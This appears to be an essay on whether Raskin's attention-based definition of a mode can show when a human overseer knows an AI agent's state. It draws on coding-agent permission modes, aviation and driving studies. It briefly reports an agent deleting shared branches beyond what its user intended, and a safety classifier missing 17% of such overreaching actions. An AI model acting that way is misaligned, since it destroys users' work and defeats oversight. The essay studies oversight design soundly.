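# Can Raskin's definition of a mode tell us when a human overseer is aware of an AI system's state?

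## Modes, mode errors and the work of an overseer

In interface design, a mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets or carries out a person's actions. For example, pressing the A key produces a small letter when Caps Lock is off and a capital when it is on. The person may have switched Caps Lock on several minutes earlier or brushed the key by accident. A mode error is an action that would be right in the state the person thinks the system is in but is wrong in its actual state, such as pressing the usual keys for a password without realizing that Caps Lock is on.

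Errors of this kind delay a typist by a few seconds, but they can be far more serious when a person is supervising an autopilot or an AI agent with access to a company's servers. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Jef Raskin, the interface designer who began Apple's Macintosh project, called an interface modal for a given action when its response depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state. His condition about attention suggests a test for the supervisor of an AI system: the supervisor is aware of the system's state if and only if they are attending to it. Whether this test works is an open question.

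### What goes wrong in a mode error

The usual account of mode errors comes from psychology. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, in most of which people did something they had not intended, and sorted them by where the action went wrong. Some actions go wrong while the person is forming the intention. Others go wrong when the learned routines that carry out the intention are activated, as when Norman sets off for the fish shop, follows the more practised route and ends up at home without any fish. A third group goes wrong because a routine is triggered at the wrong moment.

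Norman classes mode errors as errors in forming an intention, because the person has misclassified the situation. His main example is a text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of restoring it. The user had a sensible intention, chose the right keys for it and pressed them correctly, and was wrong only about the editor's mode. The same pattern occurs without computers. One man in Norman's collection raised a hand to take off his glasses and found his fingers snapping together, because he was not wearing any.

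Watching how carefully someone acts will not reveal a mode error, because the action itself may be flawless. Norman adds that people catch their slips by comparing what they expected with what happened. When the mode is wrong, the result is often the first sign of a mismatch, and with the experimental editor that sign came too late.

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox and later Apple who spent years removing modes from text editors, defined the mode itself more narrowly. *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* repeats the definition he first published in 1981, in which a mode is a state of the user interface that lasts for some time, is not tied to any one thing on the screen, and serves only to "place an interpretation on operator input". Caps Lock meets all three conditions, but bold type on a heading does not, because it is a property of the heading.

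Tesler's last clause fits AI agents poorly. A setting that lets an agent delete files without asking affects what the operator's typed words lead to, but it also governs what the agent does over the next hour, while the operator types nothing. A definition suited to agents therefore has to cover how a system acts on a person's input as well as how it interprets that input.

### Supervising a machine that acts

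An overseer is a person responsible for monitoring an AI system and for approving, correcting or stopping what it does. Overseers see the results of their actions less directly than a typist, who presses a key and sees the letter. Engineers were studying this kind of role, under the name supervisory control, long before there were AI agents.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must act on new information fairly independently, with only a blanket authorisation from the person.

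The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. A person running a coding agent follows the same steps when they decide what to change in a program, type a request, watch the commands go by, interrupt if one looks wrong, and word the next request more carefully.

Sheridan and Hennessy write that the supervisor "cannot simultaneously be aware of all events", because these systems are complex and act partly on their own. They ask for a design that supplies only the information a particular decision needs. They add that because the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, he or she may not know its state, that is, whether it is adjusting its actions to feedback from the task or merely executing a command. A year earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had discussed in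 *Ironies of Automation* how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

The change of role matters for mode errors in two ways. One instruction can set off dozens of actions, so a single wrong belief about the system's state affects all of them. A supervisor who wrongly expects the system to stop and ask also has less reason to watch it closely, and so is less likely to catch the mistake.

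### One instruction in three permission modes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a current example. The user types a request, and a language model called Claude works on it by reading files, editing them and running commands on the user's computer. A permission mode is a setting that determines which of these actions need human approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, and three are enough to show their range.

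In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely, but the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The bypassPermissions mode turns off the prompts and safety checks except in a few cases, such as commands that would delete the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

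Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can inspect them afterwards. For the actions it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the decision. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons through whatever the first one flagged.

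A case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents shows clearly how the modes differ. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's files, and they can be stored on the user's machine or on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. Suppose a user makes the same request in each mode, with no special rules in place, and the agent proposes the same command every time.

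| Permission mode | Label in the status bar | What follows the proposed deletion |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Manual | manual mode on | A prompt shows the command, and nothing happens until the user answers |
| Auto | auto mode on | The classifier reviews the command and should block it, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible; the agent then looks for another way |
| No checks | bypass permissions on | The command runs at once |

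The outcome is least certain in auto mode, where a user who is right about the mode may still be wrong about what will happen next. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent. These figures describe the original classifier, and Anthropic has since moved to a newer model.

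A user can reasonably type "clean up old branches" in Manual mode, where the prompt will show how the agent has interpreted the request. A user who types the same words with all checks off, believing the session is in Manual mode, has made a mode error in Norman's sense. Talking to the agent does not change the setting because, as Anthropic notes, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, not the model. Suppose the user adds "wait until I review before deleting anything". In Manual mode, the prompt would have appeared anyway. In auto mode, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block the deletion. With checks off, little besides the model's own compliance prevents it from deleting branches before the user reviews them.

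### Displayed, attended to, known

Three questions in this example are easy to confuse: whether the interface displays the state, whether the user is attending to it, and whether the user knows what it is.

Claude Code displays its permission mode in the status bar. This label has become more important because the default mode has changed. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026 interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode unless a setting overrides it, whereas earlier versions started in Manual. In a terminal, a notice appears only the first time the new default takes effect. After that, the status bar still shows the correct mode, but a user who learned the program under the old default may never look at it.

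Caps Lock has the same weakness. O'Reilly's *Nonobvious Modes* points out that the key's indicator light is easy to overlook. A larger signal helps, though less than one might expect. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992), Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton asked 12 experts and 12 novices to insert text using a simulated version of vi, an editor with separate modes for typing and for moving around. A second computer interrupted them every few seconds with a small task. In some conditions, the entire screen turned dark pink whenever the editor was in typing mode. Participants switched modes from the keyboard in some conditions and held down a foot pedal while typing in others.

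The pink screen reduced mode errors, and the pedal reduced them more. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11 to 16% of the variance in errors, compared with 4 to 5% for the screen colour. The pedal also shortened the time people needed to resume editing after an interruption, but the colour did not. A second experiment, with 15 experts, compared the keyboard and the held pedal with a pedal that switched modes at a tap. Under the stricter error count, the tapped pedal did no better than the keyboard and the held pedal beat both, so the benefit came from actively holding the mode and not from using a foot.

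Sellen and colleagues distinguish looking at a screen from attending to the mode indicator on it, which matters for any test based on attention. The experts often had their eyes on the screen, but that does not establish that they were attending to the indicator. The experiment counted errors and did not measure attention, so its results don't show how often people failed to take in the colour and how often they took it in and then lost track. They do show that displaying a state, even across a whole screen, does not ensure that the user has it in mind when acting.

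It also seems possible to know the mode without paying attention to it. Someone who deliberately started a session in Manual mode five minutes ago, and is now absorbed in a bug, would correctly name the mode at once if a colleague asked. But the experts in the vi experiment said they were used to keeping track of the mode "in their head", and feedback still reduced their errors, so a person's confidence in such knowledge is a poor guide to how reliable it is.

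In the opposite case, a person pays attention to the state but doesn't know what it is. *Modes*, a student web page on interface design, gives the example of a flashlight with one button and a small display beside it. If the display reads "On", it may mean that the light is on, or that pressing the button will turn it on. A person can study that label closely and still get the state wrong. The permission label allows a subtler mistake. A user who reads "auto mode on" can name the state correctly but wrongly conclude that a second model checks every change, when it doesn't check edits inside the project folder.

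We can therefore ask a more exact question about Raskin's definition. If we find out what an overseer is attending to, can that settle whether the overseer knows the system's state? A positive answer would be useful, because it is hard to find out directly what someone knows. In *Automation*, Sheridan calls inferring people's mental models an art that is "still very primitive", and adds that some might say it cannot be done.

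Raskin was writing about users of interfaces, who type or click and see the machine respond to that act. An overseer of an AI system may give one instruction and then be responsible for an hour of events. The relevant state includes more than a labelled setting, because what an agent does next also depends on what it has read and the instructions it has received. Applying Raskin's definition to overseers therefore extends it, and the extension needs testing.

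## Raskin's definition, clause by clause

Under Raskin's definition, an interface is modal with respect to a given gesture if its current state "is not the user's locus of attention" and that state determines which of "several different possible responses" the gesture produces. DePaul University's course page *Modes* gives this wording next to a shorter definition by the designer Dan Saffer, who calls a mode "a fork in the rules". Saffer's definition, like Tesler's, depends only on the machine, but Raskin's also depends on the user's attention, so an interface can become modal, or stop being modal, without any change in the machine.

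Raskin opens his section on modes by calling them a significant source of errors and confusion. He then says that even interface professionals have disagreed about what counts as one.

### Gesture and state

Brown University's *The Humane Interface*, a set of student notes on Raskin's book, defines a gesture as a sequence of actions that a person completes automatically once it has started. What counts as a single gesture depends on practice. A trained typist types a familiar word such as "the" as a unit, while a beginner looks for each key separately. The University of Waterloo's *Users* (2013), a set of lecture notes, adds that a person cannot interrupt a sequence shorter than one or two seconds once it has begun, and that interrupting a longer one takes conscious thought.

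The user's awareness of the state therefore matters only when the gesture starts. If someone sends an instruction to an agent with a practised press of Enter, remembering the permission mode as the key goes down doesn't help.

Raskin understood "state" broadly. In *Looking for a Humane Interface* (1997), he counted more than 300 preference settings on the computer in front of him. He also treated the active application as part of the state, because the same habit can work in one program and fail in another. Even within a single document, spell checking may work differently when the user moves into a region that belongs to another application.

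Guido van Rossum (2003), the creator of Python, describes customised settings as long-lived modes in his review of Raskin's *The Humane Interface*. Four of the five programmers on his team used the same editor on the same operating system, but none of the four dared to use another's keyboard because each had customised the editor differently.

The definition is loosely worded, because it refers to the state of the *interface* in the condition about attention and the state of the *system* in the condition about responses. With Caps Lock the two are the same, but an AI agent has much state that its interface never displays. On a literal reading, the condition about attention would also always hold, because nobody can attend to the whole state of a computer at once. The sensible reading is that the user must attend to the part of the state that the response to the particular gesture depends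 on.

### At most one locus of attention

The University of Waterloo notes define a person's locus of attention as the feature, object or idea "about which you are intently and actively thinking". The concept rests on Raskin's (2000) distinction, in *The Humane Interface*, between the cognitive conscious and the cognitive unconscious. He wanted these to be limited engineering terms, free of the philosophical history of the word "conscious". The cognitive conscious deals with new circumstances and makes decisions, one at a time, while the cognitive unconscious runs many routines at once, as long as they do not branch.

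Modes cause trouble because they make the result of a habitual action depend on the system's state. Pressing A is a habit for anyone who types, but if the result depends on Caps Lock, the typist has to check Caps Lock first. A habit cannot include that check, and the typist is usually thinking about the sentence. In his 1997 article, Raskin argues that people can be conscious of only one thing at a time, with exceptions too few to matter in most interface design, and that anything else they do at that moment must be automatic. Interfaces nevertheless require users to be conscious of both their task and the system's state. He concludes that mode errors are "a consequence of the human's single locus of attention". Attention may not really be single, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people working on a task often stop thinking about the system's state.

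People do not fully control where their attention goes. In O'Reilly's *Locus of Attention*, an extract from the book, Raskin notes that you can bring something to mind on request, such as the last letter of your first name, but cannot deliberately put a thought out of mind. A boy told not to think about an elephant will think about one, and if the conversation moves on, the thought fades within moments without any decision on his part. Raskin chose the word "locus", meaning a place, partly because "focus" can be read as a verb. An overseer can resolve to keep the permission mode in mind, but may stop thinking about it just as quickly, without deciding to.

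Perceptions fade quickly too, and many never become memories, so a glance at a status bar is weak evidence of what the person has in mind a minute later. Moving from one locus of attention to another also takes about ten seconds, according to the University of Waterloo notes. That figure cannot apply to switches that people make repeatedly, since the participants in the vi experiment kept editing while being interrupted every three to six seconds.

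People can also become absorbed in what they are attending to, and the deeper their absorption, the stronger a signal has to be to draw them away. Productive work requires some absorption, but Raskin used a story from aviation to illustrate its dangers. The Waterloo notes mention the story without identifying the flight. The best-known accident of this kind is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in December 1972. As the aircraft approached Miami, the crew lowered the landing gear, but a light that should have confirmed it was locked did not come on. They circled over the Everglades while they investigated. The gear was down, but the bulb had burned out. While the crew worked on the light, the autopilot stopped holding altitude, and nobody noticed the descent in time to prevent the crash.

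Raskin writes that people under stress concentrate "more and more on but a few features of their environment", and that they are less likely to see hints and help messages as they become agitated. People are therefore most likely to miss a mode indicator when something has already gone wrong.

### The definition as a formula

Let *g* be a gesture, *u* a user and *t* the moment when the user starts the gesture. Let *R*(*g*, *s*) be the interface's response to *g* when the relevant part of its state is *s*. The two conditions are then:

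- *D*(*g*): the response depends on the state, meaning that there are two possible states *s*₁ and *s*₂ for which *R*(*g*, *s*₁) ≠ *R*(*g*, *s*₂).
- *A*(*u*, *t*): the current state is the user's locus of attention at *t*.

The interface is modal when the response depends on the state and the user is not attending to it:

*M*(*g*, *u*, *t*) ⇔ *D*(*g*) ∧ ¬*A*(*u*, *t*)

Caps Lock illustrates all four combinations. The A key depends on it, and the space bar does not.

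| Gesture | User is attending to Caps Lock | User is not attending to Caps Lock |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Pressing A | Not modal | Modal |
| Pressing the space bar | Not modal | Not modal |

Suppose a writer switches on Caps Lock to type an acronym. When she presses A, the response depends on whether Caps Lock is on, but she is attending to that state, so the interface is not modal with respect to the A key. Three lines later, the response still depends on Caps Lock, but she is thinking about her argument instead, so the interface has become modal with respect to that key. The space bar produces a space whether Caps Lock is on or off, so the interface is never modal with respect to it, whatever she is thinking about.

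Nobody can therefore classify an interface as modal once and for all. A designer can establish which gestures depend on the state, since that is a fact about the machine. But whether the interface is modal also depends on who is using it and what that person is thinking about when the gesture begins. The answer can differ between two people at identical keyboards, or for one person from one minute to the next.

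An interface can be modal without causing an error. Someone who types all day with Caps Lock off, and never thinks about it, is using an interface that is modal with respect to every letter key. They make no errors from this because their habit happens to match the state. Van Rossum's colleagues were in the same position at their own desks. They probably weren't thinking about their customised settings, but their habits had formed around those settings. The same habits produced errors when they used a colleague's computer.

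### Why "not modal" does not mean "aware"

Negating the formula shows what it means for an interface not to be modal:

¬*M*(*g*, *u*, *t*) ⇔ *A*(*u*, *t*) ∨ ¬*D*(*g*)

An interface is not modal for a gesture if the user is attending to the interface's state or if the response never varies. If we know only that the interface is not modal, we cannot tell which condition holds. Suppose an agent may read files without approval in every permission mode. It then responds the same way in all of them to a request to read a log, so the interface is not modal for that request, whether the overseer knows the current mode, is wrong about it, or has never heard of permission modes.

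A common summary of Raskin's definition is that an interface is not modal while the user is fully aware of its state. This summary adds a premise to the definition. Write *K*(*u*, *t*) for "user *u* is aware of the state at *t*". The summary is then *K* → ¬*M*. When the response to a gesture depends on the state, ¬*M* is equivalent to *A*, so the summary holds only if *K* → *A*, meaning that anyone who is aware of the state must be attending to it.

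Raskin's definition does not contain this premise, and it gives a different answer from the summary in ordinary cases. For example, a user who deliberately chose Manual mode and is now absorbed in a bug can still name the mode if asked. The interface is not modal for that user under the summary, because the user is aware of the state, but it is modal under the definition for any request whose outcome depends on the mode, because the user is thinking about the bug.

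The summary may seem natural because Raskin, in the 1997 article, treats paying attention to something and being conscious of it as the same thing. The premise is true almost by definition if "aware" means conscious of the state at this moment, but it is a psychological claim that could be false if "aware" means able to report the state and act on it correctly. An overseer needs at least that ability.

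A test that treats attention as equivalent to awareness also needs the converse, *A* → *K*, meaning that anyone who attends to the state knows what it is. Someone who studies an ambiguous label and misreads it seems to be a counterexample. The definition provides neither premise. It specifies when an interface is modal, so any conclusion about what the user knows has to come from evidence about people.

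### The vi experiment as a test of the mechanism

Raskin attributes mode errors to users' attention having moved from the state to the task. If he is right, a signal that users can easily ignore should prevent fewer errors than one that reaches them whatever they are doing. Sellen and colleagues compared two such signals eight years before his book appeared, in the experiment with the pink screen and the foot pedal.

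Their participants had to find every word printed in capitals and insert the string "errorerror" after it. Each block of text had about 190 words, 75 of them in capitals. The experimenters deliberately chose a string without h, j, k or l, the keys that move the cursor in this editor, so a misplaced keystroke usually revealed which mode the person thought the editor was in. A run of j's in the text meant that the person was trying to move the cursor while the editor was inserting. An "err" typed in navigation mode meant that the person was trying to insert text.

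For each interruption, a second computer beeped and displayed a digit from 1 to 6, and the participant had to click the matching button among six in random order. The beeps became more frequent the longer the participant waited. Participants were told to respond as quickly as possible, but they tended to finish moving to the next word, or typing the current one, before responding. This fits Raskin's view that attention does not move instantly on command.

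The pedal accounted for roughly three times as much of the variance in errors as the pink screen. Sellen and colleagues warn against reading too much into that ratio, because the size of such effects depends partly on how strong the experimenters make each signal. A flashing screen might have worked better, or it might have been too distracting.

Experts working from the keyboard often pressed Escape after an interruption to make sure they were in navigation mode. If they were already in it, the editor only beeped. The experimenters' liberal count includes these extra presses as mode errors, and their conservative count leaves them out.

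The habit of pressing Escape first removes the need to pay attention to the mode. Pressing j either moves the cursor down or inserts a letter, depending on the mode. Pressing Escape and then j moves the cursor down in both modes, so *D* is false for the combined gesture and the interface is not modal with respect to it. The experts did not have to find out which mode the editor had been in, because they put it into a mode they knew. Similarly, an overseer can set the permission mode explicitly before an important request, without first checking what it was.

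The pedal also let users return to editing more quickly after each interruption. This may have reflected less confusion as well as fewer errors, because part of the time taken to resume presumably went into working out the mode. Experts and novices benefited similarly. In the second experiment, the held pedal had a similar advantage over the keyboard, but the times varied more and the result was not statistically significant. The evidence that the pedal prevents errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces confusion.

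The novices often checked the screen deliberately when they came back from an interruption, and they benefited from the pink screen even when they were also using the pedal. The pink screen helped the experts when they used the keyboard but not when they used the pedal. The experts also made more errors on average than the novices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can tolerate errors because they are so good at recovering from them. If so, relying on experienced overseers is a concern when a system's actions cannot be undone.

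The results support Raskin's account of displays, but they do less to show why the pedal works. Holding a pedal differs from seeing a colour in several ways at once, because the user actively maintains the signal, feels it instead of seeing it, and does not have to look away from the text. The second experiment, with the tapped pedal, did not separate the effort of holding the pedal from the sensation of pressure. Sellen and colleagues propose a further experiment in which a device would press on the user's arm while a mode was active.

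### Quasimodes

Raskin used the term "quasimode" for a state that lasts only while the user physically maintains it. Holding down the foot pedal or the Shift key creates one. Caps Lock has the same effect on letters as Shift but stays on by itself, and Sellen and colleagues expected such latching mechanisms to produce more mode errors. Raskin's main example was LEAP, a search function that works only while the user holds down a key below the space bar with a thumb. Van Rossum, who had seen Raskin demonstrate it, writes that it is impossible to forget you are holding the key down, and attributes this to the part of the nervous system that keeps track of the muscles.

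Sound can also reach people who are not looking at the mode indicator. Sellen and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Monk gave each keystroke a sound that depended on the mode, and mode errors fell by a third. The sound came only after a key was pressed, so it could not prevent the first wrong keystroke. A user holding down a pedal gets feedback about the mode before they act. Sellen and colleagues suggest that a continuous tone, with a different quality for each mode, could do the same.

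Quasimodes are a problem for the definition. A person who holds Shift to type a capital letter is usually thinking about the word, so the state of the Shift key is not their locus of attention. The response to the A key depends on that state. Read literally, the definition makes this interface modal, even though Raskin recommended quasimodes as the alternative to modes.

One solution is to treat Shift+A and A as different gestures. Each then has a single fixed response, so *D* is false for both and attention does not matter. This preserves the definition but does not explain why people so rarely confuse the two gestures. The other solution is that the pressure on the finger makes people aware of the state without their attending to it, so *K* → *A* is false. The first vi experiment favours the second solution, because people who returned to the editor with a foot on the pedal resumed faster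 and needed less time to work out the mode. If this solution is correct, the best-known remedy for mode errors works because awareness does not always require attention.

Quasimodes require physical effort and good timing. The Brown University notes compare some key combinations to Twister for the hands, and say that designers use quasimodes mostly for commands, which users give less often than they type content. Participants in the vi experiments sometimes pressed or released the pedal a fraction of a second too early or too late. In the second experiment, this happened 18 times with the held pedal, an average of just over once per person. Some participants in the first experiment thought their foot would eventually get tired, although none said it had.

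Sellen and colleagues therefore recommend held controls for brief, frequent interruptions to a main task. But an agent's permission mode may have to stay on for an hour while the overseer does other work. Holding a key for that long is impractical and would remove most of the benefit of delegating the task.

### The defence of obvious modes

Some designers think Raskin's hostility to modes went too far. *Modes, Quasimodes and the iPhone*, a post on the blog Ignore the Code, defends how Apple added copy and paste to the iPhone. Many outside designers had proposed quasimodes, such as holding a second finger on the screen while selecting text. Apple instead introduced a real mode, in which the user presses and holds until a magnifying loupe appears, lets go, and can then drag the ends of the selection. The post argues that doing things in sequence is often easier than doing them at the same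 time, and that a two-finger gesture makes it impossible to use the phone with one hand.

The general argument is that modes cause problems only when they make a computer behave unexpectedly, and that these problems disappear if a mode is obvious, is easy to leave and interferes with few of the user's actions. *Modes Are Not Always Bad*, an extract from a book by O'Reilly, adds that removing every mode makes an interface more complicated, because it must offer many more actions at any one time. A mode is harmless if the user switched it on intentionally, it stays entirely obvious while active, and the user always knows how to leave it.

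The blog's historical example supports its case less than it seems to. The original Macintosh had no separate mode for renaming files. Users just selected an icon and typed, and because the computer selected the startup disk by default, people who began typing renamed their disk by accident. Apple later solved the problem by adding a mode. But the original design already met Raskin's condition about responses, since typing did different things depending on whether an icon was selected. Sellen and colleagues describe accidental renaming as a common mode error of that interface. Apple's fix replaced a state that users could easily overlook with one they had to enter deliberately.

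Raskin's reply would probably concern the requirement that the mode stay obvious for as long as it is active. In O'Reilly's *Applications Abolished*, another extract from *The Humane Interface*, he argues that users need to be conscious of which application is active, but cannot reliably do this when their locus of attention is their task. The same reasoning applies to a mode that was obvious when the user switched it on. Vim, a successor to vi, displays its mode at the bottom of the screen, but the user is looking at the insertion point in the text. Van Rossum writes that after a few seconds' distraction you may miss the indicator and start typing in the wrong mode, as he had done many times. Designers cannot solve the problem by asking people to confirm their actions, because users can develop a habit of confirming without thinking about the decision again, as Raskin concedes in his errata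 to *The Humane Interface*.

The two sides agree that if a mode is at the centre of the user's attention, the interface is not modal by Raskin's definition, and he has no objection to it. They disagree about how often this happens, which depends on the task. On the iPhone, the user drags the ends of the selection, so what they are working on shows that the phone is in selection mode. In vim, the mode indicator is separate from the text, and a person can write for a long time without looking at the indicator. A coding agent's permission label is more like vim's indicator than the iPhone's selection. It is accurate and always available, but the overseer is usually reading the agent's work instead.

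## Is attending to a state the same as being aware of it?

A test that treats attention as equivalent to awareness is correct only if both *A* → *K* (anyone attending to the state knows what it is) and *K* → *A* (anyone who knows the state is attending to it) are true. Psychologists have evidence on both claims, much of it from pilots, drivers and radiologists, but how to interpret that evidence depends on what "aware" means.

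### Three levels of situation awareness

Aviation researchers often use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the current situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. The overseer of a coding agent reaches level 1 by reading the label "auto mode on". They reach level 2 by understanding that a second model now reviews the agent's commands but not its edits inside the project folder, and level 3 by expecting that model to block a vague request to delete branches.

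Endsley treats situation awareness as the product of several processes, including attention, perception, analysis and matching what one sees against long-term memory. Attention alone can therefore produce level 1 awareness at most, because a person can keep looking at the words "auto mode on" without learning what auto mode does.

Knowledge also guides attention. In Endsley's account, a person's mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves) directs their attention to what is worth checking. An overseer who doesn't know that the permission mode affects deletions has no reason to look at the label before asking the system to delete something. An apparent lapse of attention may therefore result from a lack of knowledge.

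Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew accepted a late change of runway and asked to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts marked with the letter R. They entered R into the flight computer, but in its database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

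During those minutes, the crew were presumably thinking hard about the automation because they did not understand it. Endsley classes this as a loss of level 2. She adds that the pilots were aware of their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close they were to the terrain. Cali is an ordinary counterexample to *A* → *K*, since people often attend to a state because they don't know what it is.

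### Pilots who looked at the mode and did nothing

An accident investigation can rarely establish what a crew looked at. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded where pilots looked in a simulator study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. The pilots used real airline checklists and took instructions from a controller in another location.

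The researchers built in events that required the pilots to monitor the automation, including a runway change that deleted the take-off speeds, new altitude restrictions, and moments when the display showed a false mode. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

One event involved vertical navigation (VNAV), in which the autopilot follows a programmed profile of climbs and descents. In the submode VNAV PTH, the aircraft starts down at the planned point, but in VNAV ALT it holds its altitude and flies past that point. The researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, with the label on display. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label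 but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

Failing to look can therefore explain at most seven of the 16 cases. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the nine who looked either did not register which submode was active or did not understand what it would do. Raskin's definition correctly classes the interface as modal for a pilot who takes in "VNAV" but not "ALT", because that pilot has not attended to the part of the state that matters. But a pilot who takes in the whole label and still expects the aircraft to descend has attended to the state without understanding it.

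Sarter and colleagues concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes contributed to the problems, as did displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe. That suggests at least some of the nine had read the label properly. Pilots also often failed to pay attention to the mode. Over the whole flight, they watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels, and they frequently failed to notice when the automation changed mode.

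### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a similar gap between looking and understanding among drivers. They tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, in a car that steered and controlled its own speed on a test track. After the car had followed another vehicle for half an hour, that vehicle swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

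In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

In the second experiment, the car did not brake. The 16 drivers read a short manual explaining that they had to supervise continuously, and received a warning whenever they looked away for too long. With these warnings, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Five drivers still hit the garbage bag, and all five had their eyes on the path ahead throughout the last five seconds.

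The third experiment tested whether better instruction would help. In a half-hour class, sixty drivers were told explicitly that the car could not detect objects on the road. Half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen drivers crashed. Nine of them had received the reminders, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

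Victor and colleagues describe these drivers as having crashed with their eyes on the object, but in the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the path in the last five seconds. Only 7% of those who did not crash glanced away, so looking at the road still helped. Even so, most of those who crashed did not glance away. The two groups differed more clearly in trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed in these two experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

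The 28% is not an estimate for public roads, because staff rode in the car, the participants knew they were in a study, and the inflatable car did not look real. A simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, nevertheless had a similar result. Drivers with automation began to steer or brake later than drivers in manual control, although there was no consistent difference in when they first looked at the hazard.

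A defender of Raskin could object that these drivers were attending to the obstacle and not to the state of the automation. That may be true of many of them, but it does not seem true of a driver in the second experiment who was about to steer and held back because they "thought the car would steer away from the bag". This driver was thinking about what the automation would do, and predicted it incorrectly.

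### The reply that gaze is not attention

Raskin's locus of attention is whatever a person is actively thinking about, which may not be what they are looking at. A defender of his definition can therefore accept the cockpit results and deny that the nine pilots were attending to the mode. Mumaw and Billman give good grounds for this reply. Pilots sometimes think about a holiday or a family matter while facing their instruments, or look at one display while working out what a controller has just radioed. Even a deliberate check can fail, as it did on Spanair Flight 5022, which crashed on take-off from Madrid in 2008 after a visual check did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position.

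A well-known experiment shows how large the gap between looking at something and being aware of it can be. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, though more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the experiment alongside 13 other medical papers.

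Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They attribute this to the experts' learned skill at filtering out what is irrelevant to the comparison. Choosing observers by ability may not help much either. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and how often people notice unexpected objects.

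The gorilla figures do not transfer directly to a permission label. Hults and colleagues define inattentional blindness as requiring an object that the person had no reason to expect, because people who know that something might appear will devote some attention to it. An overseer who knows that the mode can change divides their attention between the mode and the agent's work. The gorilla is a closer match for events the overseer has never considered, such as an agent starting a task that nobody gave it.

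So the reply is sound, but if looking at the label no longer counts as attending to it, recording where overseers look cannot show that they pass Raskin's test. A defender then needs some other sign of what a person was attending to, one that doesn't depend on what the person turned out to know. Otherwise, the defender can say that any pilot who looked at VNAV ALT and misunderstood it was not really attending to it. *A* → *K* would then be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it, and we would have to find out whether someone knew before we could tell whether they were attending.

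The reply also doesn't explain every case. It may account for the radiologists and some of the pilots, but the crew at Cali and the driver who waited for the car to steer misunderstood the automation even though they were thinking about it.

### Knowing a setting without thinking about it

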